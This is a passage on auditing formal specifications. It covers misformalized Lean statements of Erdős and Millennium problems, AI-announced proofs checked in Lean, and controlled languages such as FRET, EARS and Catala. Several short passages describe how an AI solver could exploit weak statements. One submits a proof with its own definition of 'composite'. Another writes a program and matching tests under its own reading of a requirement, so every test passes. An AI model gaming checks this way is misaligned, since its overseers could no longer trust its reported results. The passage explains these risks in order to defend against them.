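The semantic errors are hard to see for someone who knows the mathematics but not the library. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + 3*x* + 1. It required the coefficient of *x*ⁱ to be odd for every natural number *i*. But in Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for each power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition. The corrected version checks coefficients only up to the degree. Under the wrong definition, a theorem about all polynomials with odd coefficients is vacuously true and trivial to prove, while the statement that such a polynomial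 exists is false.

Another definition, of polynomial growth in groups, was wrong because it included the case *n* = 0. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements one can reach by multiplying at most *n* generators never exceeds *C* · *n*ᵈ, for some constants *C* and *d*. For *n* = 0 one can reach only the identity, so the count is 1, but *C* · 0ᵈ is 0 unless *d* is 0. This forced *d* to be 0, which leaves only finite groups and excludes the integers under addition, a textbook example of polynomial growth. The corrected definition requires *n* > 0.

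A small error can also make a formal statement misrepresent the problem. The question in Erdős Problem 944 is whether, for every *k* from 4 upward, there is a graph that needs *k* colors and has certain other properties. (A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and joined points must have different colors.) The formal version fixed the set of points before *k*, so the same set had to have a suitable graph for every *k*. No finite set can meet that requirement, because a graph never needs more colors than it has points.

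One problem in the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems relies on an implicit convention. It concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, and the question is whether some member of the first plus some member of the second must be composite. Green meant this for large *N*. The formal version covered every *N* from 1, and for *N* = 1 both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

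Of the 291 cases, 252 (87 percent) were mistakes in translating the source. A reader could catch many of these mistakes by comparing the formula with the source clause by clause, the method that worked best for the developers in Kaufman's follow-up study. The comparison would not help with the other 39, because the English was incomplete or wrong and the formula may have matched it perfectly.

The 291 cases don't give an error rate, since they include only errors that somebody noticed. People are also much more likely to notice an error that makes a famous problem trivial than one that changes its meaning slightly.

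### An audit of one hundred statements

A frozen sample gives a better estimate. The maintainers publish snapshots of the collection and never correct them afterwards, so that scores for different AI systems stay comparable. From the first snapshot they drew 100 statements at random from everything except the open problems: 50 solved research problems, 43 tests and basic facts about definitions, and 7 textbook problems. They later audited all 100 by combining corrections already made in the repository with manual reading and checks by language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements:

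- 7 differ slightly in meaning from what the formalizer intended, but are valid problems and at least as hard.
- 4 have no proof as they stand.
- 3 are weaker than intended, so a proof of them might not establish the intended result. At most 2 of these have a trivial proof.

*Formal Conjectures* treats 14 percent as a lower bound, because the audit counts a statement as faithful if nobody has found an error in it. If the auditors missed a third of the errors, which would be good by the standards of the reading experiments, the true figure would be 21 percent. The rate may be higher for research problems, because nearly all the tests in the collection have machine-checked proofs, so hardly any of them can be unprovable. If all 14 errors were among the 50 research problems, 28 percent of those would be unfaithful.

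The 3 weak statements matter most to someone who relies on a proof to accept a result. The 4 unprovable ones can't lead anyone to accept a bad proof, because no proof exists. About 3 percent of the statements here still had a gap after expert review, compared with 10 percent of the specifications in the invented comparison of two audits. With a sample of 100, though, the rate in the whole snapshot could be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. The result is encouraging, but most of these statements are short and come from number theory or combinatorics. Mathlib already supplies most of the definitions in those fields, while no such library exists for the payroll of a national railway.

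### Why proof attempts expose errors

DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations, including some that human reviewers had approved.

A reader comes to a formula with an idea of the problem and tends to think about the interesting cases, so someone studying sums of large sets is unlikely to consider *N* = 1. A prover works from the formula alone, and the formal statement of Green's problem is easiest to settle at *N* = 1. The participant who imagined a suicidal robot did something similar by hand. It helps to try both to prove and to disprove a statement, because a surprisingly easy proof suggests that it is weaker than intended, and an easy disproof suggests that it is too strong. An easy result of either kind is suspicious for an open problem, since mathematicians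 have usually tried for years to solve it.

Proof attempts can't expose an error that leaves a problem as hard as before, and the 7 slight shifts in meaning are errors of this kind. Whether attempts expose other errors also depends on how much computing the prover gets. AlphaProof made ten attempts on each statement in the frozen sample and disproved none, although 4 were unprovable.

Provers settle weak statements more easily than faithful ones, so a few weak statements can account for many of the reported solutions. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 open problems and 30 of the formal statements are much too weak. A prover that settles 1 percent of the faithful statements and half of the weak ones will report about 25 solutions, and 15 of those will not solve the intended problem. The weak statements make up 3 percent of the collection but produce about 60 percent of the apparent successes.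 The maintainers therefore inspect a statement again whenever someone settles it.

Even when an agent legitimately settles a formal statement, the result may need interpretation. AlphaProof Nexus, an agent system from DeepMind, worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. In Problem 741, one of the other three, the difficulty was the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to *N* in the set approaches as *N* grows. If that share never settles on one value, the set has no exact density, only an upper and a lower one. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the claim for lower density is still open.

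### Formulas and texts that corrected each other

Three other Erdős problems show how comparing a formula, a proof and an English text can reveal errors in any of them. The formal statement of Problem 124 at first contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which made the theorem weaker because it covered fewer cases. Boris Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to prove this statement, but the proof did not use the extra hypothesis, so it also proved the intended theorem.

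In Problem 728 the fault was in the English. The problem asks whether, for given positive constants ε and *C*, there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a* and *b* are both larger than ε*n* and

*a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* + *b* > *n* + *C* log *n*

If ε is less than 1, setting *a* = *b* = *n* solves the problem as written, because *a*! *b*! then equals *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, and *a* + *b* = 2*n* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n* for large *n*. This can't be what Erdős wanted to know. The corrected version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit, *a* + *b* < *n* + *C′* log *n*, which rules out this solution for large *n*. An auditor who compared the original formula with the original text would have found that they agreed.

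For Problem 978, repeated attempts at formalization led to a better English statement. The original problem was whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* with integer coefficients takes (*k* − 2)-power-free values for infinitely many *n*, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides *f*(*n*). When *k* = 3, no prime can divide *f*(*n*), so *f*(*n*) must be 1 or −1, and a cubic polynomial takes those values only a few times. The answer is also trivially no if some prime to the power *k* − 2 divides every value of *f*. The revised problem excludes both cases, along with degrees that are powers of two. An expert would probably have passed over the trivial cases, but in Lean the formalizer has to exclude them explicitly.

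Lahiri's view that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct is hard to apply to Erdős's problems, because Erdős is dead. Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, in effect decides what they mean. For the 68 conjectures in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 formal statements from Formal Conjectures and used software to translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

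### From the audited statement to the proved one

After auditing a statement, people still need to check that the proof they receive proves that statement. Lean's Comparator, which takes a trusted challenge file and an untrusted solution, is meant to do this. Suppose someone submits a solution to Green's problem with their own definition of "composite" that includes 2. The theorem would look exactly like the one in the challenge file, and Lean alone would accept the proof.

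Comparator rejects this solution because it also compares every definition the statement depends on. Its axiom check catches unfinished proofs too, because Lean records the placeholder for a missing proof as an axiom. Comparator compiles both files in isolation, then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, ignoring any result from the submitter's own copy of Lean.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, an AI agent may freely alter its own copy of Mathlib, because only the text of its solution leaves the agent's machine. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation around it. They also need sufficiently powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

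Matching is harder when a problem asks for a value, because the solver then supplies part of the statement. If nobody has fixed the kind of number in "½ × 2 = ?", a solver can answer 1, using fractions, or 0, using Lean's natural numbers, where 1 divided by 2 is 0. Formal Conjectures now fixes the kind of number in advance. A person still has to judge whether an answer is informative, because a solver asked for the smallest number with a certain property could reply "the smallest number with that property" and easily prove it.

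If a statement existed before the proof, the solver can't have shaped it to fit the result. In 2026 people confirmed two announced results by proving statements already in Formal Conjectures. One was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the other was a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

### Navier–Stokes: a faithful statement and a choice of problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. AI agents found the argument in about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to write and check it in Lean. The formal statement came from Formal Conjectures, and OpenAI changed only technical details such as imports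 and notation. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The remaining question was which problem OpenAI had solved. The official prize description accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps flowing smoothly, either in unbounded space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, contains proofs of C and D. But proving C does not disprove A, because fluids may always flow smoothly with no outside force and still break down under a carefully chosen one.

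The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof and says it will not claim the Millennium Prize* called the external force the crux of the claim. The formal statement is faithful to the official prize description, which accepts a result with such a force. But the description is underspecified for someone who wanted to know about fluids without a force, and comparing the Lean code with it would not reveal this.

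An older Lean version of the problem was much worse. Lean developer Kim Morrison warned about its last line (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), which required either a smooth solution or a breakdown, but only for a single problem with fixed initial data. That comes close to requiring that something either happens or doesn't. Tomas Skrivan later found that a claimed solution of the prize problem used the same collection of statements (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). He thought the statement was wrong and asked whether any expert had checked it. Even if Lean had accepted the claimed proof, the proof would have settled very little about fluids.

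### Yang–Mills: definitions that experts had to settle

OpenAI supplied both the formal statement and the proof for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It claimed that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five experts, who started with the Lean version. On 3 November the committee members, Douglas and colleagues, wrote that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal proof.

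In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, so the construction met stronger conditions than those in the theorem OpenAI had offered as evidence for it.

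Douglas and colleagues don't explain the gap in that statement, but in an extreme version, the theorem would assert only that some quantum field theory exists. Mathematicians define a quantum field theory by a list of axioms that it must satisfy, and a free field, whose particles never interact, satisfies such a list. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, had proved this in Lean in March, using the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a variant of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms. The theorem would therefore follow from the free field and have nothing to do with the strong nuclear force. The statement also has to connect the theory to the Yang–Mills equations, and it takes a specialist to judge whether a proposed connection is strong enough.

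One of the committee's members, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the problem's official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Witten. Nobody working on an Erdős problem has that advantage. Even so, the audit took weeks, and the committee drew much criticism for withholding the proof in the meantime. It concluded that a short delay was worthwhile, because for this kind of problem a computer can establish whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. But it also thought that physicists in general should decide on such a policy. Until they do, it will immediately release whatever OpenAI sends, marked as unassessed.

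### The Riemann hypothesis: one day

For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's definition of ζ had already received the scrutiny that the Yang–Mills definitions still needed, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could spend their day on the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, which several independent checkers then accepted. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The Chinese outlet Huxiu, in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), reported that Claude wrote con-leche, so one checker had the same origin as the proof it checked. The official kernel and the third-party checkers reduce this concern.

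Alpöge also announced a proof of the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis. Huxiu points out that this name is accurate only in the sense that the additional theorems concern Dirichlet L-functions. Some mathematicians use the term for a much larger family of functions.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument came to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released only the Lean code, so a direct audit was hardly possible. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. A direct audit can be quick when the output is wrong, because one serious gap is enough to reject it, but to accept Masullo's draft, readers would have had to check all 940 pages.

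The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can understand such a proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered the objection about correctness a few hours later, about as well as anyone could. The objection about understanding is still valid, and Torres agrees that the checks do not explain the proof. The formal statement requires only a valid proof. Mathematicians who also want to learn why the hypothesis is true would reject some proofs that Lean accepts, so even this carefully vetted specification is incomplete for their purpose.

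### Agreement before the proof arrives

"The zeros of ζ lie on a line" and "Yang–Mills theory exists" are equally short in English, but a formal version of the first is easier to audit. Number theorists agree on what ζ is, and anyone who doubts Mathlib's definition can compare it with a textbook. There was no accepted formal definition of "a Yang–Mills theory" to compare with, so the five experts had to decide what would count as one before they could say whether OpenAI's theorem was strong enough. A reader who knows Lean perfectly but not quantum field theory could not have done this.

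Much of that work can be done before anyone has a proof, when nobody is waiting for the result and no solver stands to gain from a weak statement. The proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which includes 10,000 lines of new definitions, still needed such an audit in November 2026. If an AI system proves it before then, mathematicians will have to read those lines to know what it has proved.

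## Controlled natural languages for people without formal training

Many of the people who ought to approve a specification can't read Lean or temporal logic. They can instead read a *controlled natural language*, a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar and, in the formal varieties, a fixed logical meaning. Software turns each sentence into a formula, and the approver reads only the sentence. The indented English in Siu's flag game didn't make people more accurate, but a language designed for the purpose might do better.

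Tobias Kuhn's 2014 survey rates 100 controlled natural languages for precision, expressive power, naturalness and simplicity. Ordinary English scores highest for expressive power and naturalness and lowest for precision and simplicity. Propositional logic, which has little more than "and", "or" and "not", has the opposite scores. The controlled languages fall between these extremes, and a designer who wants more precision usually has to give up some naturalness or expressive power.

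Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, is precise but still reads like English. Software translates it into first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". "Every customer has a card" becomes:

∀*x* (customer(*x*) → ∃*y* (card(*y*) ∧ has(*x*, *y*)))

Attempto uses fixed rules to avoid ambiguity. One rule is that "every" and "a" appear in the formula in the same order as in the sentence. "Every customer has a card" therefore means that each customer has some card, possibly a different one, while "a card belongs to every customer" means that all the customers share one card. By another rule, "a customer enters a card with a code" means that the customer uses a code to enter the card. Someone who means a card that has a code must write "a card that has a code".

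Kuhn tested Attempto by showing participants pictures of small worlds and asking which statements were true of each picture. Participants judged Attempto statements more accurately than statements in a simplified logic notation, and they learned Attempto faster. But the pictures showed static scenes, whereas software requirements mostly describe what must happen and when.

### One requirement in FRET

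NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates restricted English into temporal logic. Pressburger (2022), in *FRET Tutorial*, starts from an ordinary requirement for an aircraft: the autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected. With the names shortened, the first attempt in FRET's language is:

*If hold_on the autopilot shall always satisfy level.*

FRET splits the sentence into fields:

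| Field | In this sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Omitted | The rule applies to the whole run |
| Condition | if *hold_on* | The rule takes effect when *hold_on* becomes true |
| Component | the autopilot | The part of the system responsible |
| Timing | always | From that moment on |
| Response | satisfy *level* | *level* must be true |

The component doesn't affect the formula. The rest of the translation is mechanical. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for a version of FRET that also handles probabilities. The steps below leave the probabilities out. *S* stands for "hold is on" and *A* for "the aircraft is level". G means "now and at every later moment", and X means "at the next moment".

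1. The timing and response give G *A*.
2. The condition takes effect when *S* changes from false to true, which is ¬*S* ∧ X *S*. The response is due from the next moment: G((¬*S* ∧ X *S*) → X G *A*).
3. *S* may already be true at the start, so the software adds *S* → G *A*.
4. An omitted scope adds nothing.

Together, steps 2 and 3 are equivalent to a shorter formula:

G(*S* → G *A*)

Under this formula, once the pilot has switched altitude hold on, the aircraft must stay level forever, even after the pilot switches it off. Pressburger's next slide reads "but this is not what I mean…". The second attempt moves the "if" into the response:

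*The autopilot shall always satisfy if hold_on then level.*

This becomes G(*S* → *A*), so the aircraft has to be level only while hold is on. The two formulas differ by a single G. A third attempt limits the rule to cruising. Mavridou, in *Let's speak FRETish*, derives its formula in the past-time logic that FRET also produces, where H means "at every moment so far":

H(*cruising* → (*S* → *A*))

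The mistake in the first attempt is more dangerous than most overspecification because a proof attempt might not expose it. The specification rejects any autopilot that lets the pilot descend after using altitude hold, but an AI agent could write an autopilot that never descends again and prove that it satisfies the specification.

### Sentences with an unsuspected meaning

The first attempt shows the characteristic failure of these languages. A sentence that reads naturally has an exact meaning its reader doesn't suspect, and because it reads naturally, nothing prompts the reader to look that meaning up. FRET's published rules produce other cases:

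| FRET sentence | What it means |
|---|---|
| When *overload* the breaker shall satisfy *off* | The breaker may switch off an hour later, because an omitted timing means "eventually" |
| When *cruising* the autopilot shall always satisfy *level* | Once cruising begins, the aircraft must stay level forever |
| When in *cruising* mode the autopilot shall always satisfy *level* | The aircraft must be level while cruising |
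| In *flight* mode, when *close* the aircraft shall within 3 seconds satisfy *warning* | A warning that lasts an instant is enough, and none is due if flight mode ends within the 3 seconds |

Adding "in" turns the condition of the second sentence into the scope of the third. The last row is a shortened collision warning from Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*.

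In FRET, "when", "if" and "upon" all refer to the moment a condition becomes true. Mavridou and colleagues added "whenever", which applies at every moment the condition is true. The altitude requirement seems to need this word, and "whenever *hold_on* the autopilot shall immediately satisfy *level*" works. But if "always" replaces "immediately", the formula is again G(*S* → G *A*), and the aircraft can never descend once *hold_on* has been true.

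The translation itself is unlikely to be at fault. Conrad and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that the formulas FRET generated in 2022 accept exactly the behavior that the language's definition allows. For the 2025 extension, Mavridou and colleagues compared generated formulas with expected answers on random models, and found that they had themselves used the keyword "optional" where they needed "weak". An intermediate language uses both keywords for intervals that may never end, but with "optional", a rule for take-off mode would not have applied to an aircraft that never left that mode. Even the designers of a controlled language can therefore misuse an English word that has an exact meaning in it, and Mavridou and colleagues say that someone inspecting the formulas by hand could easily have missed the mistake.

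FRET also helps users notice when a requirement doesn't mean what they intended. It explains each requirement in words and with a diagram, and has a simulator in which users can switch *hold_on* on and off and see when the requirement fails. Another check looks for sets of requirements that no system could meet. In Mavridou's example, an autopilot is in a transition state. One requirement sends it to standby when the pilot is in control, and another sends it to normal operation when the sensor data is good and the system is supported. If all these conditions hold at once, the autopilot can't obey both requirements. The first version of the altitude requirement would pass this check unless another requirement told the aircraft to descend.

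Even with this help, reading the sentences takes time. Mavridou and colleagues wrote 21 requirements for an aircraft's sensors with an industrial partner who knew formal logic. They needed about 30 hours of discussion, nearly an hour and a half per requirement, to confirm that the formulas meant what the partner intended. The partner thought that typical engineers could use the language, but that conditions and modes go beyond a novice's intuition. In the published table, the English version of one requirement still specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the FRET version specifies more than 0.9999. The English is presumably a slip for 99.99%, so the formal version is more reliable here.

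Familiarity should make requirements faster to read. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues report in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* that developers needed help at first but soon became effective because their requirements followed recurring patterns. Mavridou and colleagues found that five sentence forms covered 70 percent of the 334 requirements they could express, but most of those requirements came from published papers and benchmarks. Only 3 of their industrial partner's 21 requirements used one of the five forms, so an auditor in industry may need to learn many more forms.

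### Testing readers' intuition

In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people read such sentences as their designers intended. The language, HanforPL, consists of fixed sentence patterns with blanks, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most T time units". The participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, saw a requirement in each of 17 patterns, with four timing diagrams per requirement, and judged whether each of the 68 diagrams satisfied its requirement. Software determined the correct answers. The researchers analyzed answers from 36 participants.

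The 26 people with no training in HanforPL got 75 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The 10 with some training got 79 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience in formal logic was strongly associated with higher scores (correlation 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering showed no clear effect.

The averages hide large differences between phrases:

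| Phrase | Defined meaning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| R holds | R is true all the time | 99% |
| if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second | S must be true for a while, and may then stop | 89–92% |
| R holds after at most 1 second | From then on, R must stay true | 53% |
| if R holds, then S holds as well | S may also be true without R | 61–64% |
| … then T holds afterwards | T must follow at once | 42–53% |
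| once R becomes satisfied … | Only a change from false to true counts | 11–17% |

The percentages are for the diagrams that tested the point in question. The second and third rows use "holds after at most" with different meanings. Henkel and colleagues call this an oversight in the language's design, and they left it in to see which meaning people would choose.

In the diagrams for the last row, R was true from the start. Under the definition, R never *becomes* true there, so the requirement is not triggered. Most people assumed that R had just become true. In FRET they would have been right, because a condition that is true at the start of the scope does trigger the requirement. Someone who knows one of these languages well can therefore misread the other.

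Scores far below 50 percent also mean that readers share the same wrong interpretation, so a second reader would not help much. But Henkel and colleagues deliberately chose many awkward cases, and people did well on the patterns that industry uses most. An error rate of one in four therefore overstates how often people would misread typical requirements.

The task was also easier than an audit, because participants only had to decide whether the sentence allowed a behavior they were shown, whereas an auditor has to think of the troublesome behavior first. Nobody in the study read formulas, so the study can't show how much the English helped.

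### Sentence patterns compared with temporal logic

The idea of fixed patterns goes back to the late 1990s, when Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected several hundred temporal specifications and identified the recurring forms. For example, "*a* precedes *b*" means that *b* may happen only after *a*, and "*a* leads to *b*" means that every *a* must eventually be followed by *b*. An expert writes the formula for each pattern once, and everyone else fills in the blanks. The patterns can still mislead, since "payment leads to receipt" allows a shop to give one receipt for two payments, but users can learn these traps once for each pattern.

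Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, and property specification patterns, compared these patterns with temporal logic and with a language for queries about streams of events. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students to one of the three, and the students used it to express rules about loans, hospital treatment and building renovation. Three experts graded how much of each rule's meaning the answers captured. The average scores for the 207 students in the analysis were:

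| Students | Patterns | Event language | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 50% | 38% | 28% |
| Master's | 47% | 50% | 31% |
| Either course, with at least a year in industry | 49% | 44% | 31% |

The students did clearly better with patterns than with temporal logic in every row, but even with patterns they captured only about half of the intended meaning. They had prepared from a short document handed out a week earlier, so trained engineers should do better. The students were also tested on writing, and people may recognize a correct sentence they couldn't have written.

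An owner would have learned little about which language worked better by asking the students how confident they were. On the master's course, those using temporal logic thought 46 percent of their answers were correct, and those using patterns thought 51 percent were. This 5-point difference was much smaller than the 16-point difference in their scores.

Czepa and colleagues' own article contains an example of how easily temporal logic goes wrong. It gives a formula for the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened":

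¬*activity*₂ U *activity*₁

The article defines U ("until") so that it also requires activity 1 to happen at some point. Suppose activity 1 is evaluating the risk of a loan and activity 2 is signing the contract. If the customer withdraws the application before either happens, nobody has broken the rule, but the run violates the formula. The article presents the formula as correct, although it also defines a weaker operator, W, that doesn't have this problem. Somebody who used the pattern "*activity*₁ precedes *activity*₂" would not have had to choose between the two operators.

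### EARS: fixed sentence shapes without fixed meanings

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) asks much less of its writers. It dates from 2009, and Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues (2017), in *Just Formal Enough?*, list Rolls-Royce among the many organizations that use it. It has five templates:

- The system shall *respond* (always).
- When *something happens*, the system shall *respond*.
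- While *in some state*, the system shall *respond*.
- If *something unwanted happens*, then the system shall *respond*.
- Where *a feature is included*, the system shall *respond*.

Writers can combine the EARS keywords, but EARS has no rule for translating the result into a formula. "While" suggests a period and "when" suggests a moment, as in FRET, but EARS doesn't define what the system must do if the triggering event recurs before it has responded. Lúcio and colleagues built a separate tool, EARS-CTRL, which restricts EARS requirements for controllers to a glossary of terms so that software can analyze them.

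In *An Experiment in Requirements Engineering and Testing using EARS Notation*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues gave ten engineers, researchers and managers a ten-minute tutorial and asked them to rewrite three requirements for industrial control software in EARS. All ten used the first template for a rule about user accounts. For "The software shall warn the user of malware detection", four used only "when", four used only "if … then", one used "while" and one combined three templates.

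The choice between "when" and "if … then" hardly matters, because it only marks whether the event is unwanted. "While" could change the behavior, since it suggests a warning that stays on the screen as long as the malware is there. The third requirement, that only authorised devices may connect to a network, is riskier to rewrite. "When an authorised device asks to connect, the system shall connect it" sounds close to the original but doesn't forbid the system from connecting unauthorised devices.

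The participants complained mainly that the original requirements were incomplete. One asked what should happen when a device is not authorised. Like Meyer's formal notation, the templates prompt such questions mainly from the person who writes the requirement.

EARS has reached many more people through AI coding tools. Amazon's Kiro, introduced in 2025, turns a user's request into a list of requirements in EARS form, which the user can edit and approve before an agent writes the code. A requirement might read, "When a user enters a wrong password three times, the system shall lock the account." This is easy to read and approve, but it leaves unclear whether the three attempts must be consecutive and how long the lock lasts. If the user doesn't specify these details, the model will fill them in.

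Kiro can also check the code by deriving general properties from the requirements and testing the program against them on many random inputs. But if the model takes "three times" to mean three times in the life of the account, it can write both the program and the property that way, and every test will pass. The user's own reading is therefore still the main check on the requirement itself. FRET users can at least look up what their sentence means, while EARS users have no definition to consult.

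### Catala: legal text and code side by side

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues developed in France for tax and benefit law, keeps the statute in its original wording instead of restating it in a controlled language. Programmers write a short block of code under each passage, and lawyers and programmers then review the text and code together.

Catala's designers use Section 121 of the US tax code as one of their examples. It lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly. An ordinary program would probably combine both rules in one condition, far from the text of the law. In Catala, the first paragraph becomes a general definition of the limit, and the later one becomes an exception that overrides it. A lawyer can therefore compare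 one paragraph with one block of code, which resembles the clause-by-clause method that worked for the developers in Kaufman's study. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict.

When Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation. In later work on the housing benefits, a program that analyzed date calculations exposed several that were ambiguous. For example, adding a month to 31 January could give the last day of February or the first of March, and a claimant's eligibility may depend on which. Most readers would not notice this ambiguity in a statute that says "one month later", and a lawyer comparing the statute with code that adds one month would see no difference.

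Catala doesn't give the auditor less to read, because the code contains every rate, threshold and exception in the law. The code also calculates the result, so the lawyers are auditing the output itself. This fits the earlier tax example, in which a faithful specification could hardly be shorter than the program. But Catala does let lawyers take part in the audit. A lawyer who couldn't review a benefits program alone can still spot a missing exception when the paragraph that creates it is directly above the code.

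## Tables and diagrams that experts in the field can check

Catala lets a lawyer compare one paragraph of law with one block of code. Engineers have used a similar idea since the 1970s, splitting a rule into cases and listing them in a table. The table has an exact logical meaning, so software can search it for gaps and contradictions. An expert in reactors or aircraft who doesn't know formal logic can still read it one case at a time.

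### A shutdown rule in two columns

Suppose a reactor has two pressure sensors, A and B, and should shut down if either one reads high. An engineer drafts the table below, where T means true, F means false and a dash means that the condition doesn't matter:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A reads high | T | – |
| B reads high | – | F |
| Shut down? | Yes | No |

A case applies when the readings match every T and F in its column. The table defines a function from readings to actions if exactly one case applies to each possible combination of readings. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, split this into two checks. If *A* stands for "A reads high" and *B* for "B reads high", the checks on this table are:

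- Coverage: *A* ∨ ¬*B* must always be true.
- Disjointness: *A* ∧ ¬*B* must never be true.

The table is incomplete and inconsistent. If only B reads high, neither case applies, so the table gives no instruction for the reactor. If only A reads high, both cases apply, and the reactor must shut down and keep running at the same time.

A gap leaves some behavior unspecified, so a program can do anything when only B reads high and still have a valid proof. The effect of an overlap depends on how the formal language treats it. If a program must obey every case that applies, no program can satisfy the conflicting cases, and the mistake shows up when the proof fails. If a program needs to obey only one of those cases, it can ignore a high reading from A.

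Three columns correct the table:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads high | T | F | F |
| B reads high | – | T | F |
| Shut down? | Yes | Yes | No |

This version passes both checks, but so would a version with "No" in case 2, which ignores sensor B. The checks can't show which action is right, and they don't cover possibilities that the table leaves out. A dead sensor doesn't read high, so if both sensors fail, case 3 applies and the reactor keeps running. A plant engineer might well notice that. Software would detect it only if somebody had declared that a sensor can be high, normal or failed, and had written the table in those terms.

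### Gaps that two review teams missed

In the late 1970s Kathryn Heninger, David Parnas and colleagues used tables to write the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. Their approach became the Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method. Heitmeyer and colleagues later ran an automatic checker on a revised version of the A-7 document. Two teams had already reviewed it carefully, one of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and one of engineers who maintained the software.

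The checker reported 19 errors in 36 condition tables. Two were false alarms. The other 17 were missing cases in 11 tables, so nearly a third of the tables still had a gap after both reviews. In nine of the 17, a variable had a third possible value that the table didn't cover, much like the failed sensor. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reader can spot an overlap from the table alone, but has to know every value a variable can take to spot a gap. That information was elsewhere in the document or missing from it.

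The checker found 57 overlaps in the tables for switching between modes, which were much longer, with 700 rows in total. In one overlap, the navigation system could enter either of two modes if the Doppler radar came on at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and certain other conditions held. Many of the overlaps came from the prose documents the tables were based on. A few may be harmless because the events can't happen. An author may also leave a choice open on purpose, as the seL4 team did with its scheduler. All the checks together took about four minutes on a 1990s workstation.

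Mechanical checks don't find every error. *SCR*, by Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, describes a project in which Rockwell-Collins engineers found 24 errors in the requirements for a flight guidance system. They found a third while writing the tables, a third with the checker and a third by running the specification in a simulator.

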